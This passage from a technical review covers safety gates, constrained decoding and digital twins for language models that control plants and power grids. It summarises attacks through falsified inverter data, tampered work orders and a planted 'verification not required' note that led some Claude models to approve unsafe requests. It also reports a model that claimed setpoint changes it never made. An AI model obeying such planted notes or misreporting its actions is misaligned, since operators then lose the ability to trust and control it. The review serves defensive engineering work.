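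In a second experiment, models had to write a program equivalent to a given one. In the harder version, they succeeded in 118 of 150 attempts with ChopChop, and in none with only the grammar or with no constraint. A model constrained only by the grammar once wrote an English sentence introducing its answer, which the grammar accepted as a series of function calls. A permitted set for a plant should therefore list device names explicitly instead of accepting any word in their place.

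Plant rules often involve numbers, which ChopChop's method handles poorly. *AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) passes the check on each token to a solver, a program that searches for a proof or a counterexample. In its tests, CodeLlama-13B wrote C functions for 77 tasks under three rules: no division by zero, no use of a null pointer and no use of a variable before it has a value. The solver took a median of 1 or 2 milliseconds to reject a bad token, but 1.1 to 2.0 seconds to approve a good one. Between 22% and 25% of the checks timed out at 5 seconds.

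A designer then has to decide whether to accept or reject a token when the check gives no answer. Rejecting it preserves the guarantee but may block a good program, while accepting it lets generation continue but leaves the token unverified until a later check succeeds. Maghera and colleagues accepted such tokens, and because their software could not go back and replace them, a later failure left the program broken. They call checking at the finest level mostly infeasible and recommend checking at the end of each statement, where far fewer continuations are possible.

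In a plant, such a check would naturally come at the end of a command, where a gate could do it equally well. The tank doesn't need a solver, because software can compare the level with 40% before generation starts and compile only the commands that pass.

*Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar separation for robot planning. One automaton checks the tokens of each action. Another checks the order of whole actions, such as opening the dishwasher before putting a plate in it, and changes state only when an action is finished. For a typical household task, the two automata had 57,000 states in total and needed 1.6 gigabytes of memory, whereas a single combined automaton would have had 350 million states and needed 107 terabytes.

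They tested the method on 342 household tasks in a simulator called VirtualHome, with Llama 3 8B as the model.

| Method | Plans that ran to the end | Plans that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Model without constraints | 23.6% | 21.3% |
| Mask for syntax only | 97.3% | 1.4% |
| Search through the action rules, no language model | 93.1% | 83.8% |
| Masks for syntax and actions | 87.5% | 81.7% |
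| Full Meta-Ctrl | 97.7% | 90.4% |

With the syntax mask, almost every plan ran but almost none achieved anything, because the model drifted to the shortest valid text. The share of commands that execute can therefore be a misleading measure of a controller's performance. Meta-Ctrl's action rules include the goal of the task, and a simple search through them, with no language model, reached the goal in 83.8% of cases, compared with 90.4% with the language model. Most of the success therefore came from the specification, and the language model added about seven percentage points. If a plant's engineers can specify goals and conditions this fully, an ordinary planner may succeed in most cases without a language model.

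The method depends heavily on that specification. The prompts for 100 tasks in another simulator, BEHAVIOR, left out most of the conditions for each action. On these tasks, the share of plans that ran rose from 16% to 89%, but the share that reached the goal rose only from 10% to 34%. On VirtualHome, newer models started higher than Llama and finished at about the same level, with Qwen3-8B rising from 50.8% to 90.7%.

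Yidou-Weng and colleagues also ran 60 trials on a real robot arm. All 60 constrained plans obeyed the rules, and 51 succeeded physically. The other 9 failed because of errors in perception and grasping. Without constraints, 3 plans were valid and 2 succeeded. The guarantee covers only the state detected through the robot's cameras, so it fails if a closed door is detected as open.

### How a mask changes the choice

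Suppose the tank is 85% full, the heater is on and the outlet is shut. The sequence rules forbid OPEN OUTLET while the heater is on but allow OPEN INLET and HOLD. The model's probabilities do not reflect these rules. It gives OPEN a probability of 0.9 and HOLD 0.1. After OPEN, it gives OUTLET 0.99 and INLET 0.01.

| Command | Model alone | With token masking | Model's distribution restricted to permitted commands |
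|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN OUTLET | 89.1% | 0% | 0% |
| OPEN INLET | 0.9% | 90% | 8.3% |
| HOLD | 10% | 10% | 91.7% |

The last column comes from deleting OPEN OUTLET and dividing the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.109. This keeps HOLD about eleven times as probable as OPEN INLET. Token masking instead makes OPEN INLET nine times as probable as HOLD, and adds water to a tank that the model's most probable action, OPEN OUTLET, would have drained.

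The reversal happens because the software chooses OPEN before it applies the ban on OUTLET. OPEN can still lead to a permitted command, so the mask leaves its probability at 0.9, even though the model would normally follow it with a forbidden token 99% of the time. At the next token, the mask allows only INLET, so its probability rises from 0.01 to 1.

*AdapTrack* derives the general rule. Let $Z(s)$ be the product, over all steps of an output $s$, of the total probability that the model gave to the tokens the mask allowed. For two permitted outputs,

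$$\frac{P_{\text{mask}}(s)}{P_{\text{mask}}(s')} = \frac{P(s)}{P(s')} \cdot \frac{Z(s')}{Z(s)}$$

$Z$ is 0.01 for OPEN INLET and 1 for HOLD, so the mask multiplies the odds of OPEN INLET against HOLD by 100, from 0.09 to 9. In general, masking raises the relative probability of outputs whose later steps had low probability under the model.

This can happen even when the forbidden commands are not likely. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) considers strings of five binary digits in which a string that starts with 0 may continue only with 0. Seventeen strings qualify, so a model that gives every string equal probability should produce each of the 17 with probability 1/17. Under masking, the first digit is still 0 half the time, so 00000 appears with probability 1/2.

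Setting the temperature to zero doesn't help. The software then picks OPEN because 0.9 exceeds 0.1, and opens the inlet every time. Choosing the permitted command with the highest overall probability would always give HOLD.

### Corrections and their cost

The exact correction weights each token by the chance that the model would go on to a permitted ending. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) writes $h(y)$ for this chance after the partial output $y$, and shows that the correct probability of the next token $v$ is

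$$P(v \mid y) \cdot \frac{h(yv)}{h(y)}$$

In the tank example, $h$ is 0.109 at the start and 0.01 after OPEN, so the correct probability of OPEN is $0.9 \times 0.01 / 0.109$, or 8.3%.

For a programming language, nobody can calculate $h$ exactly, because that would require adding up the probabilities of every possible continuation. The simplest alternative is rejection sampling, in which the model generates freely and the software discards any forbidden result. This gives the right distribution, but it takes about nine attempts on average when the permitted share is 0.109, and a million when the share is one in a million.

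ASAp, the best-known algorithm for grammar-aligned decoding, records each forbidden output it encounters and subtracts that output's probability before trying again. In the tank example, one failed OPEN OUTLET makes the next draw exact. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that the method can be slow elsewhere because it has to find each error before removing it, and the number of possible errors grows exponentially with the length of the text.

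Other methods are faster but approximate. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which makes a series of draws whose distribution moves closer to the correct one. Every draw is permitted, but stopping early makes their distribution less accurate. SHIM, the method of *The Parser Already Knows*, adjusts each masked probability by an approximate correction factor. Meta-Ctrl estimates $h$ with a small statistical model that is much easier to calculate with than the language model. A poor estimate worsens the choice among plans, but every plan is still permitted.

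In the VirtualHome results, correcting a plain mask raised the share of tasks that reached the goal from 81.7% to 90.4% under identical rules. That correction used a trained estimate, and an untrained one did slightly better, at 90.7%. Following the language model's probabilities closely is a sensible aim only if the model assigns high probability to good actions. The trained estimate followed them more closely than the untrained one, so it undervalued actions that the tasks required but the model almost never produced, such as plugging in an appliance.

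With sixteen commands, the software doesn't need any of these approximations. It can have the model score each permitted command in full, then divide each score by the total. Or each command can have a single-token label, such as a letter from A to P, so that one draw decides the whole command and an ordinary mask causes no distortion between commands. The prompt then has to explain the letters, and engineers would have to test whether the model chooses as well among letters as among words.

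### Strict formats and the quality of answers

Researchers disagree about whether constraints make a model's answers worse. Most of the measurements come from code and function calls, not from plant control. The gains for web services and for Dream-7B are evidence against a general loss. However, *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) reports a large comparison of six models writing TypeScript, in which programs written without constraints passed their tests more often in almost every setting. For Qwen-2.5-32B at the lowest temperature on one set of problems, type constraints reduced the pass rate from 82.3% to 72.3%.

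They blame the incompleteness of their constraint software, which did not support some ordinary features of TypeScript, such as calling a function before defining it. The software rejected 982 of 4,231 programs that one model had written without constraints and that had compiled. Constrained runs also ran out of time or tokens more often, but for Qwen this happened in only 3.5% of cases, too few to explain a drop of ten percentage points.

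A further experiment tested this explanation on TOML, a simple format for configuration files. With a complete grammar, constrained decoding beat free generation by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter one. When the researchers removed features from the grammar, correctness fell by up to 97%. A strict format seems to do little harm unless it rules out correct output that the model would otherwise write.

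A plant is closer to the unfavourable case, because its permitted set deliberately excludes some well-formed commands. Training can make the model more likely to choose permitted outputs. Biagiola and colleagues rewarded Qwen for programs that the constraint software accepted, which recovered about half of the lost ten points. But a plant's permitted set changes with the water level, so it is simpler to list the currently permitted commands in the prompt.

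The prompt helps because it changes the probabilities before the mask acts on them. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) measures the distortion at one step as $\log(1/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the total probability of the allowed tokens. For the token after OPEN, $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the distortion is 4.6. If $\alpha$ were 0.99, the distortion would be 0.01. Any text before the allowed tokens can change $\alpha$.

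This is the argument for letting the model reason freely before it gives a constrained final command. It might write that the heater is on, that the outlet must therefore stay shut, and that it should wait. If this reasoning lowers the probability of OPEN from 0.9 to 0.05, the final command can open the inlet at most 5% of the time. The mask still applies to the final command, so the guarantee is unchanged.

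The reasoning has to come before the command, as it does in the Stuttgart agents' JSON, because a reason written afterward can't influence the command. The extra tokens add delay to a controller that is already slow. The software must read only the final field, because the reasoning may include OPEN OUTLET as a rejected option.

### An explicit way to abstain

A mask always forces the model to choose something from the set, even if the model has no good candidate. In their survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat abstaining as a separate decision, alongside committing to a step, verifying it and going back. The tank's set has no option to abstain. HOLD might mean that the tank is fine or that the model found no suitable command, and it leaves the heater on in both cases. A separate command, CALL OPERATOR, would distinguish the two cases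 and could also trigger a fallback.

Sometimes the rules permit no output. The sum in the masking formula is then zero, and the software has nothing to draw from. For tasks that its rules make impossible, Meta-Ctrl falls back to checking only syntax. This is reasonable in a simulator, but in a plant it would remove the safety rules when they conflict with the task. The rules themselves can cause such conflicts, since Meta-Ctrl's fixed rules for BEHAVIOR rejected 17% of the benchmark's own correct plans. Instead of dropping the rules, a plant should call an operator and move to its fallback.

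Token masking also distorts the probability of CALL OPERATOR, so adding that command to the list is not enough. If the 0.1 in the earlier example belonged to CALL OPERATOR instead of HOLD, token masking would still open the inlet 90% of the time, while scoring whole commands would call the operator 91.7% of the time. Software can also abstain for the model when $\alpha$ drops below a threshold, as $\alpha$ does after OPEN. But harmless formatting can also lower $\alpha$, such as when the model is about to begin a sentence with "The", so engineers would have to set the threshold from tests.

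### What the log leaves out

With ordinary masking, the log records only OPEN INLET, not that the model's most likely command was OPEN OUTLET. Biagiola and colleagues describe a similar case from programming, in which a model was about to call `isPalindrome`, a function it had not yet defined. The constraint software blocked the name after the first two letters. The model completed it as `isNaN`, an existing function that tests for something else, so the program compiled but gave wrong answers.

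An operator would want to know about the blocked command, because repeated attempts to drain the tank could mean that a level sensor is faulty, that someone has tampered with the prompt, or that the tank needs draining and the rule is wrong. A gate that rejects OPEN OUTLET leaves a record of the attempt, but a mask leaves one only if the software stores the probabilities from before masking or the model writes out its reasoning before choosing a command.

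One compromise is to mask only for syntax, device names and ranges, and to leave the state-dependent rules to a gate. The model then can't produce nonsensical commands, but a well-formed command that is forbidden at the current water level still reaches the gate, which logs it. This approach causes more of the retries that Gu and Zhu warn about.

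## Checking the physical consequences of a permitted command

A gate receives a finished command, predicts or looks up its effect on the plant, and releases or rejects it. It can be a few lines of code that compare the tank's level with 40%, or a simulator that calculates every power flow in a grid. For a short command list, a mask can enforce many of the same rules. The two methods differ mainly in when they act and what must be correct for them to work.

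| | Mask | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | Inside the software that generates text | Between the model and the equipment |
| When it acts | Before each token | After the whole command |
| Plant state it uses | A reading from before generation | A new reading |
| What it must trust | The decoding software, and everything that carries the command to the equipment | The sensors, its own model of the plant, and the absence of any route around it |
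| What the log shows | The permitted choice | The rejected command and the reason |

When a model is slow, the reading it acts on can be out of date by the time its command arrives. An average decision on the heater rig took 34 seconds, during which a tank draining at 6 percentage points a minute loses 3.4 points. A mask built when the tank was at 42% would permit heating, but the tank would be at 38.6%, below the threshold, when the command arrived. A gate would take a second reading and reject the command. A gate also works with any model, including one whose supplier gives no access to token probabilities.

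Both methods need the plant's state, because the text of a command isn't enough to determine whether it is safe. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) prove this in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*. If a command is safe in one state and unsafe in another, a checker that sees only the text gives the same answer in both states, so it is wrong in one of them. A checker that guesses, answering "allow" with probability $q$, is right with probability $q$ in the safe state and $1-q$ in the unsafe one, so its expected number of correct answers across the two states is still exactly one.

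They then tested four small open models on 15 such pairs. For example, opening a mixing tank's inlet is safe at a level of 50% and unsafe at 96%. Without plant readings, no model got more than one pair right in the main run, even with the safety rules in the prompt. One model got three right in a rerun that allowed longer answers, but all these successes came from random variation between calls. With the readings, the models got 13, 11, 4 and 0 pairs right. An ordinary program that applied the rules got all 15, though the same rules had defined the correct answers. Larger current models would probably do better, but no model can do so without the readings. Llama-Guard 3, a model that screens text for harmful content, flagged none of the 28 commands whose safety depended on an interlock.

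### Backup controllers and shields

Putting an untrusted controller behind a trusted check is an old idea in industry. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi's *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995) presents the Simplex architecture, which they designed for factories where people were afraid to change the control software. In one of its anecdotes, a research department improved a process on a pilot plant, but the line manager refused to install the change. The technician who wrote the PLC programs had left, and the last attempt to modify them had stopped production.

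The Simplex architecture lets a plant run new software that may contain errors. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes an advanced controller that runs the plant, a simpler baseline controller as a backup, and a decision module that switches between them. Engineers certify the baseline controller and the decision module in advance, but not the advanced controller. A language model could serve as the advanced controller.

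The supervised controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 in 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. A system that the air force had begun installing in 2014 detected the coming collision, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Such a check works the same way whatever controller it supervises, so engineers don't have to verify it again when they replace the controller. This helps with language models, which suppliers replace every few months. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller, even with a backup in place.

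The decision module has to act before the plant breaks a limit. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything, but it can no longer stop. If its brakes slow it by at most 1 unit of speed per second, then at distance $d$ and speed $v$ it can avoid the wall only if $v^2 \le 2d$. In general, let $C$ be the states within the limits, and $\phi_b(t;x)$ the state after the backup controller $b$ has run for time $t$ from state $x$. The recoverable states are

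$$R = \{x : \phi_b(t;x) \in C \text{ for all } t \ge 0\}$$

A gate that checks only for $C$ would let the car reach the point where it cannot stop. One that checks for $R$ releases a command only if the backup could still keep the plant safe afterward. The backup usually has to be proven safe in advance, which is hard for complex controllers. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that checks during operation can replace this proof. In one case study, groups of simulated F-16s controlled by neural networks avoided collisions even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

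Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a controller learns by trial and error, call a similar safeguard a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places to put it. A shield placed before the controller gives it a list of safe actions, like a mask over whole commands. A shield placed after the controller replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, like a gate that can issue commands itself.

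Their example is also a hot-water tank, which holds 100 litres. An open inlet adds 1 to 2 litres a second, and users draw off up to 1 litre a second. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the inlet above 93 litres. A check that looked only one second ahead would allow it at 95 litres, because the level could reach at most 97 by then. But the valve would have to stay open for three seconds, and the level could reach 101 in that time.

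When the level gets too low, the same shield opens the inlet and keeps it open until the tank holds 4 litres. A whitelist can't do this, because it only refuses commands. On the heated tank, a gate that can issue HEATER 0 itself could protect the heater whatever the model sent, as long as the gate ran continuously. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the decision module and the safety controller run correctly in every control cycle. A gate that runs only when a command arrives would do nothing if the tank emptied while the model was sending no commands.

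*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) found that controllers trained with a shield performed better than controllers given one only after training, which had sometimes learned strategies that the shield then interrupted. Most language models would be in the second group, since their suppliers have never trained them with a particular plant's shield.

### TwinGridShield's release rule

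*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) presents a gate for language models that issue commands to a power grid. In one example, a tampered work order tells the model to open a heavily loaded line to clear a diagnostic code. The command is permitted and well formed, but opening the line would shift its power to other lines and might overload them.

The gate keeps a digital twin of the grid and tries each command on the twin first. If $x$ is the current state, $a$ the command, $\hat f(x,a)$ the state that the twin predicts and $S$ the set of safe states, the release rule is

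$$G(x,a) = \mathbb{1}[a \text{ has a valid form}] \cdot \mathbb{1}[\hat f(x,a) \in S]$$

Each bracket is 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise, so $G$ is 1 only when both conditions are true. A state belongs to $S$ if the grid is still connected, every line and generator is within its limits, and at most a fixed number of customers have lost power. The twin uses the DC power-flow approximation, a set of linear equations for the active power on each line. The equations are quick to solve but leave out voltage.

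Rafy proves that no released command takes the grid outside $S$, under three assumptions:

1. Every command to the equipment passes through the gate.
2. The equipment carries out only released commands.
3. The twin predicts exactly every quantity that $S$ depends on.

Gu and Zhu's proof needs the first assumption too. A stuck heater relay on the tank would violate the second, and a leak would violate the third. The first two depend on wiring and access control, which engineers can inspect. No model of a physical plant fully satisfies the third.

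The test used a standard grid model with 14 buses (connection points), five generators and 20 lines. The model has no useful line ratings, so Rafy set each line's rating at 1.35 times its normal flow, or 25 megawatts if that was higher. The commands changed a generator's output, opened a line, cut off part of the load at one of four buses, or did nothing.

A random program proposed the commands, and no language model was involved. The program was set to choose an unsafe command with 84% probability in 500 "attacked" trials and 6% probability in 500 ordinary ones, drawing from the eight most severe unsafe commands available. Rafy passed the same proposals through four kinds of check.

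| Check | Unsafe commands released in 500 attacked trials |
|---|---|
| None | 421 |
| Valid form only | 421 |
| Filter for suspicious text | 210 |
| TwinGridShield | 0 |

The format check blocked none of the unsafe commands, because all of them were well formed. Constrained decoding that enforced syntax, names and ranges would not have blocked them either. The text filter stopped only the attacks that contained certain visible phrases. TwinGridShield also released every safe command, and took a median of 0.18 milliseconds per check on this small grid.

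The zero is partly a result of how the test was designed. The program that labelled commands as safe or unsafe used the same equations, measurements and limits as the gate, so the two could disagree only through a programming error. Rafy acknowledges this, and says the result verifies that the software follows its own rule. The 421 is equally artificial because he chose the 84%, and it does not measure how often attacks on a real model succeed.

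The comparison between the rows shows that a whitelist with valid parameters can let through every one of a large set of harmful commands, and that a fast physical calculation can distinguish them from harmless ones if its inputs are correct.

### When the gate's model is wrong

Rafy's second experiment gave the gate wrong inputs. It started from 1,000 proposals and excluded cases in which the grid was unsafe before the command. At the 20% level, this left 954 trials with wrong loads and 841 with overstated line ratings.

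| Size of error | Unsafe actions accepted, wrong loads | Unsafe actions accepted, overstated line ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

In the load test, each bus had its own random error, up to the stated size and in either direction. Such errors partly cancel when they combine in the flow on a line. In the ratings test, every line could carry less than the gate assumed, so all the errors made the gate more likely to accept a command. Errors of this second kind seem quite plausible in practice, because a hot, windless day lowers the safe capacity of many overhead lines at once. A gate that used fixed ratings from a database would overestimate the capacity of all those lines.

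The percentages depend on the invented ratings and the mix of proposals, so they would differ on another grid. But small errors in the ratings matter, because the gate accepted about one unsafe action in ten when the ratings were only 5% too high.

An engineer can add a margin. If the gate had used 80% of the listed ratings, it would have matched the worst case in the table exactly and accepted no unsafe commands in that case. It would also have rejected some safe commands on days when the listed ratings were right.

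An inaccurate twin can cause the tank's gate to release a harmful command in the same way. Suppose maintenance has fitted the larger outlet valve, which drains 12 points a minute, but the twin still assumes 6. The outlet is open, the heater is on, there are no rules on sequences, and the language model sends HOLD at 46%. The twin predicts a level of 34% after two minutes, so the gate releases the command, but the level actually falls to 22% and the heater burns out.

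Even with a more accurate twin, Rafy's gate would check only one action against one snapshot of the grid, and would not cover voltage, fast dynamics, cascading failures or harmful sequences of individually safe commands. Its set $S$ contains the states within the limits, which corresponds to $C$ in the car example, and a grid in $S$ can still be moving toward a violation.

### When the gate reads the same false measurements

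The errors discussed so far were in the gate alone, but in many designs the model and the gate read the same sensors, so a false reading causes errors in both. If the tank's level gauge sticks at 60%, the model proposes HEATER 50, and the gate permits the command because 60% is above the 40% minimum. The gate's approval adds no evidence about the actual water level. Sha and colleagues assumed in 1995 that the controllers could observe the plant's state, and the proof for TwinGridShield depends on the same assumption.

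*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) tests what happens without that assumption. Qianxue Xia, of the University of Arkansas, is not the Xia who wrote the Stuttgart dissertation. The test uses a local distribution grid with 26 solar installations. At midday the operator limits how much power they may export, because too much would push the voltage above 105% of its nominal value. Given a request to relax the limit for a few installations, the gate has to predict whether the voltage will stay within the permitted range.

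The operator can't measure the voltage everywhere, so software estimates it from a few sensors, consumption forecasts and data that the solar inverters send through their vendors' cloud services. The software also runs standard statistical tests for bad data. In the experiment, an attacker who controlled the inverter data falsified it but kept it consistent with the other measurements, so the tests usually didn't detect the falsification.

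Xia tested each gate on 1,654 requests, all deliberately close to the limit, with the safe ones within about 1% of it. The conventional gate used a full grid simulation and the bad-data tests. With untampered data, it approved 3% of unsafe requests and rejected 3% of safe ones. Under attack, it approved 95% of unsafe requests.

Stricter thresholds worked poorly. A safety margin of 0.5% still let through 71% of the unsafe requests and rejected 51% of the safe ones. A 1% margin let through 22% of the unsafe requests and rejected every safe request in the test. Requesting a second reading from the inverters changed almost nothing, because the attacker answered that request too.

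Xia's own gate reads up to four smart meters, which report over a separate channel. For each meter $j$ it checks

$$y_j + \Delta\hat v_j \le V_{\max}$$

where $y_j$ is the voltage that the meter reports, $\Delta\hat v_j$ the rise that the simulation predicts from the request, and $V_{\max}$ the legal limit. Suppose the falsified estimate is 1.030 times nominal, the true value is 1.041 and the predicted rise is 0.012. The conventional gate calculates 1.042 and approves. The new check calculates 1.053 and rejects. As a further test, the gate carries out a quarter or half of the request and compares the actual change with the predicted one.

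This gate approved 3.1% of unsafe requests under the same attack, and none that would have exceeded the limit by more than 0.5%. It also rejected 22% of safe requests when there was no attack. Most of these were very close to the limit, where a small meter error can change the result. The gate almost never rejects safe requests farther from the limit, so an operator could use it only for close cases.

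How the gate uses the extra readings matters almost as much as having them. When Xia fed the same four readings into the estimation software, the false data outweighed them. With settings meant to make both methods wrongly reject safe requests equally often, this version approved 32% of unsafe requests, compared with 8% for the direct check. Testing only whether the meters agreed with the estimate was weaker still, because the attacker needed to shift only a few points, by amounts that ordinary meter error could hide.

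### Attacks on the new gate

These figures come from attacks designed against the conventional gate. When Xia let the attacker adapt to each gate, 87% of unsafe requests got through the new one. The new gate measured the voltage independently, but it still predicted the rise partly from the suspect data. Xia replaced that input with the setpoints the operator had already commanded, which the attacker couldn't alter. After this change, the adapted attacks got 20% of unsafe requests through the new gate and 78% through the version with improved estimation.

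A rate of 20% is far better than 78%, but would be too high for a last line of defence. The attacker also searched a fixed list of methods, so a more inventive attacker might succeed more often. The weakness arose because every input to the calculation has to be independent, and one was easy to miss.

Ordinary mistakes in the records were harder to guard against than the original attack. If the records show a solar unit on the wrong one of the grid's three phases, the simulation adds its power to the wrong phase. In these cases, the conventional gate approved 42% of unsafe requests and the new gate approved 12%. The smart meters offered less protection here because their phase labels come from the same records. Two sources can share a clerical error even if a hacked cloud service would not compromise both. Safety standards address such common causes of failure separately.

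### Claude models with and without an enforced gate

Xia also replaced the fixed requests with decisions by three Anthropic language models (Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5). Each model could run the estimation and the simulation, read smart meters, try part of a request, and then approve, reduce, reject or escalate it. The 1,500 runs covered 150 grid situations.

Unlike the conventional gate, the models mostly did not rely on the false estimate, although Xia had expected them to. Without any gate, they chose to read the meters in 89 to 100% of runs, detected the higher voltages, and caused no violation in 174 unsafe requests under the basic attacks. With a sample of that size, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 2%.

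When the data included a note that verification wasn't required, Haiku approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter, and Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters in the wrong places. The note did not change Opus's decisions. Putting the verification procedure in the prompt did not consistently improve the results. Applying the enforced gate to the same decisions removed seven violations in total and added none. The models were also less useful than a simple script with the gate checking its decisions. In safe situations without an attack, the models released 68 to 76% of the requested power, compared with 96% for the script.

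A third experiment offered Haiku and Sonnet the gate as a tool. When its use was voluntary, Haiku called it in 93% of runs and Sonnet in all runs. Making it mandatory did not reduce violations. Haiku had 10 violations in 164 unsafe cases with the voluntary gate and 12 with the mandatory one, while Sonnet had 11 and 14. These differences are small enough to be chance. Nearly all the violations came from commands the gate had checked and wrongly approved.

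For a careful model, the quality of the check matters more than whether it is mandatory. Making it mandatory protects against a careless or manipulated model. A script that never called the gate caused 72 violations when the gate was voluntary and none when it was mandatory, because none of its commands had been approved. Operators can't know in advance whether a model will still be careful after its next update or after reading a misleading document, so they have good reason to enforce the gate anyway. The trials covered one family of models and one grid, with tools that Xia designed.

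### Between the check and the action

A command can pass a correct check and still be dangerous, because the plant can change before the equipment acts. Suppose the gate approves HEATER 50 when the level is 58% and the outlet is shut. If an operator then opens the outlet by hand before the command reaches the heater, the command is dangerous by the time the PLC carries it out. Taukoor and colleagues list protection against such changes as a requirement for any real installation, but their own tests used only clean and current readings.

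*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to add a safety margin, which is to shrink the recoverable region by the fastest possible rate of change multiplied by the time step. The earlier tank calculation used the slowest model decision, 73 seconds, as the time step, which gave a threshold of 39.3%. If a PLC checks the level every second and can turn the heater off itself, the water falls only 0.1 points between checks, and the threshold drops to 32.1% with the same 2 points for gauge error. Moving the check close to the equipment therefore makes the plant safer and allows more of the model's commands.

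A margin that allows for a falling level doesn't protect against an operator opening a valve. To cover that case, the PLC can recheck the important conditions in the same cycle that it carries out the command. The gate can also attach an expiry time and the conditions to its approval. For example, an approval of HEATER 50 might be valid for one second and only while the outlet is shut. In Xia's third experiment, an approval was bound to the exact setpoints and to the evidence behind it, so a model couldn't use it for a different command.

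Using independent evidence can lengthen the delay. Xia notes that reading a smart meter on demand takes minutes, and clouds can change solar output faster than that. An engineer may have to choose between a fresh reading from a suspect source and an older one from a trusted source. A margin can allow for the trusted reading's age, because the grid's rate of change is limited, but it can't allow for a false reading whose error is of unknown size.

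### After a rejection

Rejecting a command leaves the plant without the action the model requested, so either the model must try again, the gate must start a fallback, or a person must take over. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes a gate that defers to a human when critical information is missing and rejects a command when it has identified a hazard it can't prevent. On the tank, such a gate would defer if the level gauge gave no reading and would reject OPEN OUTLET if the heater were on.

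A retry is the cheapest response if the gate explains the problem. TwinGridShield returns a list of the limits that the command would have broken, which a model can use to correct its proposal. But each retry takes time, and each gives an imperfect gate another chance to make a mistake. If a gate accepts 5.63% of unsafe actions and a model makes ten different unsafe proposals, the chance that at least one gets through is

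$$1 - (1 - 0.0563)^{10} \approx 44\%$$

if the gate's errors are independent. At 30.09% it is about 97%. A plant should therefore allow only a few retries, and treat a run of rejections as a sign that something is wrong with the model, the sensors or the rules.

The operator also needs a reliable account of what happened, which the model may not supply. In one of the live plant runs in *Narrow and Deep* (2026), a model issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes while its responses reported five setpoint changes, four of them with supposed readbacks. Twice, its responses noted that the setpoint hadn't changed and attributed this to the plant. No dangerous command went out, but anyone who relied on the reports would have thought the plant was under active control. The operator's screen should take its information from the gate's log. *APEXA* (2026), a system for X-ray experiments, has a guard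 that blocks any reported result without an executed call behind it.

### Why doing nothing can be dangerous

Many gates leave the plant as it is when they reject a command. TwinGridShield does this and also alerts an operator or a separately certified controller. Rafy's list of commands includes "no operation", which the gate checks like any other command and rejects if the grid is already outside its limits. That rejection also results in no operation, so an overloaded line stays overloaded until the operator or the other controller acts.

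On the tank, taking no action is harmless if the heater is off. If the heater is on, the outlet is open and the level is 46%, taking no action destroys the heater in less than three minutes. The right fallback is HEATER 0, followed by CLOSE OUTLET. HEATER 0 comes first so that if the valve sticks and the tank empties, the result is an inconvenience rather than a destroyed heater. This fallback is almost always available, since cutting the power takes effect at once from any state.

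A continuous chemical reactor is harder to keep safe by rejecting commands. Suppose a stirred vessel holds the equivalent of 1,000 kilograms of water, and a steady feed of reactant releases 210 kilowatts of heat, which a cooling jacket removes. If the cooling water warms and the jacket removes only 140 kilowatts, the surplus 70 kilowatts heats the vessel by about 1 °C a minute, and the rise accelerates because most reactions speed up as they get hotter. If the model then proposes a new feed rate and the gate rejects it, every valve stays where it is and the temperature keeps rising.

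Switching everything off is worse at first because it stops the cooling and the stirrer as well as the feed, while the reactant already in the vessel keeps reacting. At the full 210 kilowatts without cooling, the temperature would rise by 3 °C a minute. A suitable fallback would stop the feed, open the cooling fully and keep the stirrer running. This takes several minutes to work, so the gate must start it while the temperature is still low enough for the cooling to keep it within the limit. The recoverable set $R$ is therefore smaller than the set of states within the temperature limit, and it shrinks when the cooling water gets warmer.

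Some systems have no state of rest. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a fixed-wing aircraft, which can't stop in the air but can fly in a circle known to be clear of obstacles. A spacecraft can use a safe orbit. For a refinery or a power grid, the equivalent is usually a reduced but stable mode of operation, which engineers have to design and test before the model issues its first command.

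The system needs such a mode even when it can call an operator. If the operator takes five minutes to reach the screen and understand the alarm, a tank draining at 6 points a minute loses 30 points. The fallback should start when the alarm sounds, without waiting for the operator, and the alarm should include the rejected command and the failed check.

The system also needs a rule for returning to normal operation. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish latched systems, which stay with the backup controller until the plant meets a stated release condition, from unlatched ones, which return control as soon as the state is safe. An unlatched gate on the reactor could stop the feed, return control to the same model once the temperature had fallen by a degree, and receive the same bad proposal. For a language model, a latch that releases only when an operator confirms is the more cautious choice, but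 every false rejection that triggers the fallback then reduces production until somebody responds.

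## Trials in plants, laboratories and buildings

Most trials measure how well a whole system held a temperature or calibrated an instrument. Few show what would have happened without the restriction on the model's commands, so the restriction's contribution usually has to be inferred from the details of each trial.

### One digit for an oven

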